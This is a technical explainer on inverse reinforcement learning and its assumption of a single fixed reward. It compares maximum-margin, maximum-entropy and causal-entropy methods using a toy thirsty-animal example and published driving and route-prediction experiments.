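# The single fixed reward in inverse reinforcement learning, and the models that let it change

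## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates, and what it holds fixed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the recorded behaviour of an agent, such as a driver, a mouse or a robot, to infer what the agent wants. IRL represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

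The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) adopts a version of it in which the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. The observer must use these to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, according to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021). The survey also describes an early engineering use that drew attention to the method, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

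Early papers nearly always referred to a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir described the field as a search for a single reward function that explains an agent's behaviour, and How and Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, said much the same of the algorithms then current. An animal that drinks until it has had enough is difficult to explain this way, because no single number describes how much it values water. Stating exactly what the search holds fixed requires a few definitions.

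### Rewards, policies and values

Most IRL methods place the agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states s, where a state describes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γᵗ of its face value;
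- a reward function R(s, a).

Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone. Ramachandran and Amir do so to avoid overfitting, because IRL problems typically contain little information about the value of actions. Often the reward has a simpler form, a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In the highway-driving example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the features φ(s) record such things as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane, and the weights w set how much each feature matters. The reward parameters are the numbers, such as w, that determine the reward function and that the method has to estimate.

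A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from state s is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s, π ]

With a weighted-sum reward, this expression splits into two factors, the weights w and the feature expectations μ(π). The feature expectations are the discounted average counts of the features under the policy, μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]. The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), because the same w multiplies every term of the sum and can be factored out.

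The best achievable value of an action obeys the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, provided that the agent chooses as well as it can from then on. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state. Real agents slip, and a model that allowed no slips could lose the true reward function at the first odd choice. Many methods therefore assume a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

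π(a | s) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b))

At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it picks the best action almost every time. Ramachandran and Amir treat α as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Economists reached the same kind of formula by another route. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for an agent that always chooses optimally but also responds to momentary shocks of preference that the observer cannot see. (In their version a smooth maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum in the Bellman equation.)

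### From behaviour back to reward

A demonstration, or trajectory, is one recorded sequence of states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as determining the reward function that best explains a set of expert demonstrations, given an MDP whose reward function is missing. IRL methods differ mainly in their criterion for the best explanation.

Observed behaviour rarely determines a unique reward function. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell, whose work in 2000 gave the field its first algorithms, with noticing that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that the same is true of any other constant reward. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, also leaves the optimal policy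 unchanged.

Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, a small MDP in which the agent keeps returning to one state. Its preferred action there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour. Boltzmann policies rule out some candidates, because a zero reward now predicts random choices and a consistent preference is evidence against it. Adding a constant to the reward still makes no difference to the policy, and doubling the reward has the same effect on choices as doubling α. Formal results on which rewards fit the same behaviour become important once someone claims to have seen a reward change.

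### Water or home

A deliberately bare example makes the later comparisons easier. An imaginary animal chooses, over and over, between going to the water and going home. Suppose that its choice has no effect on what comes afterwards. The future terms in the two Q* values are then equal and cancel, and only the immediate difference in reward remains. Call that difference x, counted in favour of water, and set α = 1. The Boltzmann policy reduces to

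P(water) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

At x = 0 the animal is indifferent. Using the difference also removes the unknown constant, because rewards of 2 for water and 0 for home give the same choices as rewards of 5 and 3.

The animal makes 100 choices while thirsty (x = +2) and 100 while sated (x = −2). The formula gives a probability of choosing water of about 0.88 when thirsty and 0.12 when sated, and the counts match these probabilities.

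| Condition | True x | Water | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | +2 | 88 | 12 |
| Sated | −2 | 12 | 88 |
| All 200 choices | | 100 | 100 |

A real animal's counts would vary from these figures by about three in each condition. The bottom row splits evenly because the animal spends equal time in the two conditions, and so neat a result could mislead. In an uneven variant, the animal goes to the water 140 times out of 200, which is roughly what the same two values of x produce if it is thirsty for about 153 choices and sated for the other 47.

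The observer sees the animal's choices but not its thirst. Whether the reward function stays constant depends on what the state includes. If the state included thirst, a single fixed function could assign +2 to thirsty states and −2 to sated ones. Adding variables like this to the state is called state augmentation. Without it, the animal's reward for the same state takes two values, and the observer has to account for both.

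### Three things "one reward" can mean

The assumption of a single reward bundles together three separate claims, and a data set can violate one of them while respecting the others.

One claim is that all demonstrators share a reward. Abbeel and Ng's method begins by averaging discounted feature counts over all m demonstrations, so differences between demonstrators are lost before estimation starts. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that pooled 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function, which they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Some of those travellers presumably cared more about scenery than others.

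Another assumption is that the reward stays the same at every step of a demonstration. Suppose the animal's 200 choices come from two recordings, one from a day when it was thirsty and one from a day when it was sated. The reward is then constant within each recording, and only the assumption that the recordings share a reward fails. If the choices come from one long recording in which the animal drinks its fill halfway through, the assumption that the reward is constant over time also fails. Ramachandran and Amir make a slightly stronger assumption, that the policy is stationary, meaning it does not vary with time or with earlier actions and observations.

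A policy can change over time even when the reward is constant. A football team that is a goal down with two minutes left plays differently than it did in the first half, though it wanted to win all along. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the policy depend on the time step when the horizon is finite, but the reward in its formula for expected return has no time index. A change in behaviour during a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of a changed reward than it may seem.

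The remaining claim is that the agent plans as if its present reward will last, since the formula for value above uses the same R in the present term and in every future term. A thirsty animal that plans this way values next week's water as if it will still be as thirsty as it is today. An agent that foresaw its own satiety would use a different reward in the later terms, and might choose differently now. The water-or-home example cannot distinguish these two agents, because the future terms cancel out when the animal compares its options. It could distinguish them if going to the water now changed which options the animal had later.

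Later models relax these claims one at a time. Some sort demonstrations into groups and fit one reward per group, so demonstrators no longer all share a reward, but the reward stays constant within each recording. Others let the reward switch or drift over time, but may still keep the planning assumption. Zhu and colleagues, for example, cut a demonstration into segments and fit a separate reward to each. They test the method on a simulated snake that chases a single rewarded cell on a 48 by 48 grid. When the snake reaches it, a new reward appears in a random cell. In this test, the method is given the times at which the reward moves. Within a segment, the formula for value still discounts that segment's reward over an endless future, so the modelled snake chases each target as though the reward would stay there forever.

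### Why one reward looked attractive

Early researchers held the reward fixed partly for convenience and partly because they thought it defined the task. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning as a whole presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ramachandran and Amir said nearly the same thing three years later, adding that the reward completely determines the optimal policy or set of policies.

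A reward can be much more compact than a policy. Abbeel and Ng's test environment is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy has to specify what to do in 16,384 states. The reward takes only 64 weights, one for each block of cells, and about nine in ten of those are zero. But compactness depends on the choice of features, and the Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters.

Transfer is probably the more important motive. Abbeel and Ng note that copying an expert driver's path down the motorway would fail because the traffic is different each time, whereas the driver's trade-off between speed and safe distance carries over. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note more generally that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. Economists rely on the same property. Rawat and Rust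 describe a study of the Danish car market that estimated buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict behaviour under tax rates with little precedent in Denmark. These uses all require preferences to stay the same when the environment changes. That seems a safe enough assumption for a driver's dislike of collisions, but an animal's interest in water plainly changes over an afternoon.

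A single reward also saves data. Abbeel and Ng prove that their method will, with probability at least 1 − δ, come within ε of the expert's performance if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear, so a huge environment with few features needs no more demonstrations than a small one. The bound is sufficient rather than necessary, and a loose one. With the grid's 64 features and γ = 0.99, an ε of 1 (one per cent of the largest possible value) and a δ of 0.05, it asks for about ten million demonstrations. Its shape is more informative than its size. The requirement applies to each reward the observer wants to learn from, so if the demonstrations come from two kinds of agent with different rewards, each kind has to supply its own m, and the observer first has to work out which demonstration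 belongs to which. Pooling avoids both costs, which is a real gain when the demonstrators do share a reward. In the water-or-home data it would double the sample from 100 choices to 200, but those 200 choices do not share a common x.

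## Maximum-margin methods: one reward that must beat every alternative

A maximum-margin method would still give those 200 choices a common x. These methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more than every alternative, by as wide a gap (the margin) as possible. They were the first IRL algorithms, and although researchers now rarely start from them, they show the single-reward assumption clearly because each one is an optimisation problem with few unknowns. In the three best-known algorithms, the reward has no index for the demonstration or the time step, so it is the same for all of them.

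### A reward that makes one policy optimal

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three procedures. Two assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell start with all the reward functions that make the observed policy optimal. There are many, including the useless zero reward, so they choose the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

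With finitely many states, the reward is a vector r with one entry per state. Zhu and colleagues, who restated the problem in 2025, write a* for the action that the observed policy takes, numbering the actions so that a* is the same one in every state. P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and p_i,a is its row for state i. The value of following the policy forever is then a vector v:

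v = r + γP_a* v, and therefore v = (I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The optimisation problem is

maximise Σ_i min_{a ≠ a*} (p_i,a* − p_i,a) · v − λ‖r‖₁

subject to (P_a* − P_a) v ≥ 0 for every other action a, and −r_max ≤ r_i ≤ r_max for every state i

The product p_i,a · v is the average value of the state that follows action a. The first constraint therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to better states than the observed one. The sum in the objective is the total, over all states, of the gap between the observed action and the best alternative. The penalty λ‖r‖₁, a constant times the sum of the absolute rewards, pushes most entries of r to zero. The limit r_max stops the gaps from growing indefinitely, since doubling r doubles all of them. An ordinary linear-programming solver can solve this problem.

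The same r appears in every row, and v is the discounted sum of r over an infinite future. The procedure for recorded trajectories replaces the vector r with a weighted sum of features, using the same weights for every trajectory.

This programme fails on the imaginary animal because a policy here has one action per state, whereas the animal takes two different actions in the same state. If the observer treats both actions as optimal, the constraints become x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies. Zhu and colleagues warn that for any agent that alternates between conflicting subgoals, the programme becomes infeasible or returns a reward of zero. But they also prove that a zero reward always satisfies the constraints, so the programme is never infeasible and would return zero.

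Zhu and colleagues also prove that a large enough λ produces a zero reward however consistent the behaviour is. A researcher who gets a zero reward should therefore lower λ first, and suspect conflicting goals if the reward is still zero. To handle conflicting goals, Zhu and colleagues fit a separate reward to each segment, as described earlier. In the snake test, with the switching times supplied, the cell with the highest estimated reward was the true target in all 48 segments, and the fitted rewards predicted 94% of the 2,022 moves. Fitting took less than half a second in total.

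### Averages over all demonstrations

The average with which Abbeel and Ng begin is their estimate of the expert's feature expectations:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

where s_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of demonstration i, and m is the number of demonstrations. The rest of the algorithm uses only this average and never returns to the demonstrations themselves.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies, which starts with an arbitrary one, and computes the feature expectations μ⁽ʲ⁾ of each policy j on it. Every round solves

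maximise Δ over w and Δ

subject to w · μ̂_E ≥ w · μ⁽ʲ⁾ + Δ for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Here Δ is the margin, and the last condition limits the length of the weight vector w to at most 1. The solution is the reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. An ordinary reinforcement-learning routine then finds the optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The loop ends when Δ falls to a small tolerance ε, meaning that no permitted w lets the expert beat every listed policy by more than ε. Abbeel and Ng note that each round is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap, where one set contains only the expert's average.

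The average also erases most of the order within each demonstration, and what little order discounting preserves does more harm than good. Suppose the animal's 200 choices come from one recording, thirsty in the first half and sated in the second, with γ = 0.99. Early choices count for more, so the discounted share of water is about 0.68. If the animal starts sated and becomes thirsty halfway through, the share is about 0.32. The animal has the same two tastes in both cases, but whether it appears to prefer water depends on when the recording began.

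Recording a thirsty day and a sated day separately avoids this distortion and gives an average water share of 0.5. If the list starts with "always water", the algorithm first finds weights that favour home and adds "always home" to the list. The expert's average is halfway between these two policies, so no weights can separate it from both. Δ is therefore zero and the algorithm stops. If the list had started with "always home", the first weights would have favoured water.

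The algorithm returns a list of policies, and a person can inspect them and choose one. Alternatively, the algorithm finds the mixture of these policies whose feature expectations lie closest to μ̂_E. The mixed policy picks one policy at random at the start of each run, using the mixture weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. In the animal example, the two policies are equally likely. The animal goes to the water every time in half of the runs and goes home every time in the other half, so the average count matches the demonstrations exactly. In the 70:30 variant, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an exact match.

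Despite this perfect match, the mixture earns much less than the real animal. If home is worth 0, the animal earns about 0.76 per choice, because it mostly drinks when thirsty. The mixture earns 0, because it drinks as often when sated as when thirsty. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of near-expert performance still holds, but it assumes a single fixed w. When the weights vary between demonstrations, the expert's average return is the average of w_i · μ_i, but matching the average μ guarantees only the dot product of the average w and the average μ. The difference is the covariance between what the expert wants and what it does, which here accounts for the whole 0.76.

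Abbeel and Ng allow for some error in the reward model. If the true reward includes a part that the features miss, performance falls in proportion to the largest value of that part. But they define that part as a function of the state, which does not include the animal's thirst.

The harm from picking one policy at random for each run depends on which part of the single-reward assumption fails. If the data come from many drivers, each with a constant taste, a mixture could produce roughly the right proportion of each type, although it could not be used to identify which driver was which. If they come from an animal that drinks its fill halfway through a recording, no run of the mixture would show the change.

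### Slack, where conflicting demonstrations go

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, keep the demonstrations apart for longer. They wanted to teach a mobile robot to plan routes across country from paths that an expert had drawn on maps. Each example i has its own map, start and goal, together with the expert's path y_i, and the method solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q over w and all the ζ_i

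subject to w · f_i(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ max_y [ w · f_i(y) + L_i(y) ] for every example i

The vector f_i(y) holds the feature counts along a path y on map i, such as how much grass or road the path crosses, so w · f_i(y) is the path's total reward. The loss L_i(y) measures how far y departs from the expert's path. A simple version counts the states on y that the expert did not visit. The constraint therefore requires the expert's path to have a higher total reward than every alternative, by a larger margin when the alternative is very different than when it is similar.

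Since one w can rarely achieve that on every map, each example gets a slack variable ζ_i, the amount by which its constraint may fall short. C sets the penalty on slack relative to the penalty on large weights, and n is the number of examples. The factors β_i correct for differences in example length, and the exponent q is 1 for linear slack or 2 for squared slack. (The paper writes γ for C.) The maps, paths, losses and slack variables are indexed by i, but all examples share the same w, so if two examples require different rewards, only the slack can account for the difference.

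We can apply this to the animal by treating each choice as one example and using a single feature that is 1 at the water and 0 at home, so x is the only weight. The loss is 1 for the option the animal did not take. Each choice of water then requires x ≥ 1 − ζ, and each choice of home requires −x ≥ 1 − ζ, with ζ ≥ 0 in both cases.

In the balanced data, when x is between −1 and 1, each of the 100 water choices adds 1 − x to the penalty and each of the 100 home choices adds 1 + x. The total is 200 for every x in that range and rises outside it. The data therefore do not determine x within the range, and minimizing the term ½‖w‖² gives x = 0.

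In the 70:30 variant, the total slack for x between −1 and 1 is 140(1 − x) + 60(1 + x) = 200 − 80x. It falls until x reaches 1, then rises. With linear slack, every β_i equal to 1 and C of at least 2.5, the solution is exactly x = 1. A planner with that reward goes to the water every time. The 140 water choices need no slack, and each of the 60 home choices needs a slack of 2.

About 41 of those 60 home choices come from the sated animal pursuing what it wanted at the time, and about 18 are slips by the thirsty animal (the counts don't sum to 60 because of rounding). Both kinds incur the same slack of 2. An analyst who kept the examples in order could notice that the high-slack choices cluster in time, a clue that the goal had changed. The maximum-margin objective doesn't use this clue, and Abbeel and Ng's average doesn't preserve it.

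The value x = 1 also says very little about how strong the majority was. With weak enough regularisation, meaning a large C, linear slack gives the same estimate for a 51% majority as for a unanimous animal. Squared slack produces a graded compromise:

| Share of choices for water | x with linear slack | x with squared slack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

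Ratliff and colleagues used squared slack in their route-planning experiments. The choice of slack makes no practical difference for the animal, because a planner that maximises reward goes to the water every time whether x is 0.02 or 1. Neither version gives rewards close to the true values of +2 and −2.

*Learning to Search*, a later and longer treatment of the method by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, moves the slack into the objective, since at the optimum each ζ_i equals the amount by which its constraint falls short. It attributes inconsistent examples mostly to human imprecision. For example, a person might draw a path that stays farther from obstacles than it needs to. If all the ground in between looks the same to the robot, a shorter path will have a lower total cost under any positive cost function, so no reward can make the drawn path optimal. The fitting procedure then keeps lowering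 the cost of that ground, which can spoil its fit to other examples that it could otherwise have matched.

Ratliff and colleagues offer two fixes. One rescales the feature counts of the drawn path and the planned path, so that a difference in length alone no longer pushes the costs down. The other requires only that some path within a corridor around the expert's line beat the alternatives. They also mention using several separate corridors for an expert who considers two routes equally good. That would accommodate indifference under one reward, but it would not help with the animal, which prefers water at some times and home at others.

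### Demonstrations that the researchers sorted first

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment tested whether their algorithm could learn very different goals. In a simulator, the car moved along a motorway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Five actions steered it into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lateral position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and Abbeel and Ng selected one of the resulting policies by inspection.

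| Style | Samples in collision, demonstrator | Samples in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
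| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two rows show why inferring rewards is useful. Both demonstrators were in collision in 6% of their samples, yet the inferred weight on collisions is clearly positive for the driver who sought them out and close to zero for the one who ignored them. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves, though they found the values generally made sense.

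However, each style had its own demonstration and its own run of the algorithm, and a person who knew the styles had sorted the data beforehand. The "right lane nice" driver spent 71% of the time in the right lane and 29% off the road to its right, and the "right lane nasty" driver did almost exactly the reverse. If their data were pooled, the average would be about 50% in each place, with collisions in 3% of samples. A mixture of policies could reproduce those figures by assigning half of all journeys to a driver who aims at other cars.

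The route-planning experiments also used demonstrations of one reward at a time. Ratliff and colleagues trained their planner on a single path along a road, drawn over a satellite image, and in a separate run on a single path that kept to the trees. On a part of the map held back from training, the planner followed roads after the first run and stayed under tree cover after the second. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld tests, too, every demonstration came from an optimal policy for one set of weights. These experiments show that the methods can learn quite different rewards when each set of demonstrations reflects a single reward, but none required an algorithm to discover that two rewards were present.

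Other problems did more to move the field on. Ratliff and colleagues complained that on real problems an optimal policy almost never matches the expert's feature counts, while infinitely many mixtures of policies do, some with wildly different behaviour. They credited Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 maximum-entropy method with resolving this, because it returns a unique stochastic policy. Rawat and Rust list maximum-entropy methods among the approaches that scale to large problems, alongside adversarial methods and estimators that use deep neural networks and need no model of the environment. Maximum-margin methods are now mainly of historical interest, though Zhu and colleagues still recommend Ng and Russell's programme to neuroscientists for its reproducibility, since it is convex and a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

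## Maximum-entropy methods: one reward behind every probability

Tossing a coin before each choice would match the balanced data as well as Abbeel and Ng's mixture does, and so would infinitely many schemes in between. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the average feature counts.

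Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. Over 200 choices, the coin tosses have an entropy of 200 bits, while the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit because only two runs are possible, all water or all home. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), illustrates why low entropy is a bad sign. Suppose a driver covers 136 miles of motorway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids motorways and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles until the totals are reached. Nothing in the data supports such a pattern, and maximising entropy rules it out.

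### Where the reward comes from

Let f(ζ) be the feature counts of a trajectory ζ, the sum of φ(s) over the states it visits. (The 2008 version does not discount.) The average over the m demonstrations is f̃ = (1/m) Σ_i f(ζ_i). The problem is then to

maximise −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, which acts as a price on violating it. With multipliers θ for the feature counts and η for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

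−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + η = 0, and therefore P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all possible trajectories ζ′.

The product θ · f(ζ) has the form of a total reward, so θ plays the role of the weights w. This reward comes from the constraints, since the derivation began without one. There is only one reward because the constraints apply to the pooled average f̃. If a separate distribution were fitted to each demonstration's own average, each demonstration would have its own θ.

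Under this formula, which holds for deterministic environments, trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. This differs slightly from the Boltzmann policy defined earlier. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann policy picks each first road half the time, because the best value available down each is the same. The route with its own first road then has a probability of 50%, and the other two have 25% each. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each route a probability of one third.

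### The same θ in every term

Fitting θ by maximum likelihood leads to the same answer as the constrained problem. The log-likelihood is a sum over demonstrations:

L(θ) = Σ_i log P(ζ_i | θ) = Σ_i [ θ · f(ζ_i) − log Z(θ) ] = m [ θ · f̃ − log Z(θ) ]

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model expects, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = m [ f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ) ]

or observed minus expected feature counts. Each fitting step raises the weights of features that the model produces too rarely and lowers the weights of those it produces too often. The log-likelihood has no local peaks to get stuck on, so the fit does not depend on where it starts.

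The first sum has one term per demonstration, but because θ is the same in every term, the individual demonstrations affect the sum only through their average, f̃. Two data sets of the same size with the same average give the same θ, even if one comes from people who agree and the other from people with opposite tastes. Keeping the order of events within each demonstration would not help distinguish them, because f(ζ_i) is a total.

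The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so computing the expected counts by listing every trajectory is impractical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

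### Water or home, with probabilities

Each of the imaginary animal's choices can be treated as a trajectory with one feature, which is 1 for water and 0 for home. The model's probability of water is then 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the formula that generated the data. In the balanced data the gradient is 100 − 200 · P(water), which is zero at x = 0. In the 70:30 variant it is 140 − 200 · P(water), which is zero at x = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

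A useful measure of fit is the log-loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the option the animal took. Guessing at random between two options gives a log-loss of 1 bit per choice.

| Data | Rewards fitted | x | Log-loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | One | 0 | 1.00 bit |
| Balanced | Two | +2 and −2 | 0.53 bits |
| 70:30 | One | 0.85 | 0.88 bits |
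| 70:30 | Two | +2 and −2 | 0.53 bits |

With one reward, the model predicts the balanced data no better than a coin flip. The rows with two rewards assume that the model also receives data on when the animal was thirsty, which gives it an advantage. That advantage would be small if the animal switched only once in one long recording, because specifying one switching point among 199 takes fewer than 8 bits, while using two rewards saves about 94 bits over the 200 choices. If the animal's thirst came and went at random between choices, specifying the condition each time would take more bits than using two rewards saves.

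The method averages the choices and then finds the reward that would produce that average. The resulting estimate of 0.85 does not match the animal's reward at any moment, or even its average reward, which is about 1.06 when the animal is thirsty for 153 of 200 choices. Unlike the maximum-margin estimate with linear slack, it does reflect the size of the majority. A 51% majority gives x = 0.04, and an animal that always makes the same choice pushes x towards infinity. But the method treats divided choices as evidence of weak preferences. An even split gives x = 0, which implies that the animal does not care whether it drinks, even though it always cares a good deal.

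This matters when someone uses the reward to predict behaviour in a new environment, which was the main reason for inferring it. Suppose the path to the water now crosses a hill, which reduces the animal's reward for going there by 1 unit. The thirsty animal's x falls to +1 and the sated animal's to −3, so with equal time in each condition the animal goes to the water on about 39% of its choices. The pooled estimate falls from 0 to −1 and predicts 27%. The model fitted the average perfectly before the hill appeared, so checking that fit could not have revealed the error.

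### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Software matched the readings to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. They described each route with 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each kind of road and counted the turns of each kind.

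Every trip has its own destination, which the model represents as a state where costs stop. The set of possible routes therefore differs between trips, and so does the normalising sum, which becomes Z_i(θ). The log-likelihood is

L(θ) = Σ_i [ θ · f(ζ_i) − log Z_i(θ) ]

with the same θ for every trip and every driver. In everyday language a driver who heads for the airport and then for a hotel has changed goals. The model accounts for this through the destination, while the weights on motorways, side streets and left turns stay fixed. Ziebart and colleagues state this assumption openly: the reward weights do not depend on the destination, so one set can serve all trips.

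Given the start and end of a test trip, each model predicted the route between them.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann policy | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others, though its lead over the Boltzmann policy was small. It also gave the observed routes a higher average log-probability, −6.85 against −7.91.

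In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the routes and added more features. With the destination known, the model predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at junctions, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on counts of past turns. It matched at least 90% of the route on 61% of trips. It could also infer an unknown destination from the roads taken so far, based on which destinations would make those roads a sensible choice. Its estimate was the average of the possible destinations, weighted by their probability. On 1,881 test routes, this estimate was off by 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip and by 3.3 km after nine tenths.

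These results do not show that the drivers shared a set of preferences. The researchers noted that they could fit separate weights for each driver, but in this paper they pooled all 25, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Their survey suggests that preferences vary. They showed 21 students maps with several possible routes and asked which they would take in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. On the most familiar map, no route attracted more than eight students in any situation, and only six students chose the same route every time. Nine disliked exploring unfamiliar areas and eight liked it.

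The additional features dealt with part of this variation by state augmentation. The researchers made copies of the road features that were active only at certain times of day or on certain days of the week. The model can then represent a driver who avoids motorways in the rush hour as having a fixed dislike of "motorway in the rush hour" instead of a changing opinion of motorways. These copies and live traffic reports together raised accuracy at junctions from 91.0% to 93.2%. For this approach to work, the researchers must know which circumstances matter and record them, and time of day is easy to record. However, the copies apply to all drivers alike, so they cannot capture differences between people.

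### When actions have uncertain results

When an action can have several outcomes, the 2008 paper approximated P(ζ) by multiplying the exponentiated reward of a trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where this goes wrong. An agent can take a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. The approximation penalizes the shortcut's good outcome by only log 2, about 0.7, and gives the bad outcome almost no weight because its reward is so low. The model therefore treats the outcome as something the agent can choose. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the safe path is always better on average.

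Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy the method maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_t−1)

Randomness in the environment no longer counts towards the total. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this removes a bonus that would otherwise draw the policy towards unpredictable parts of the environment.

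The constraint on feature counts is the same as before, and so is the multiplier θ. Setting the derivative with respect to π_t(a | s) to zero now shows that the log-probability of an action equals its immediate reward, plus the reward and entropy expected later, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Calling the first two parts Q_t and the constant V_t gives a soft version of the Bellman equation:

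Q_t(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_t+1(s′)

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

The recursion starts at the last step, where Q is just the immediate reward, and works backwards. V is the smooth maximum from the economists' version. Q, V and π all have a time index, but θ does not.

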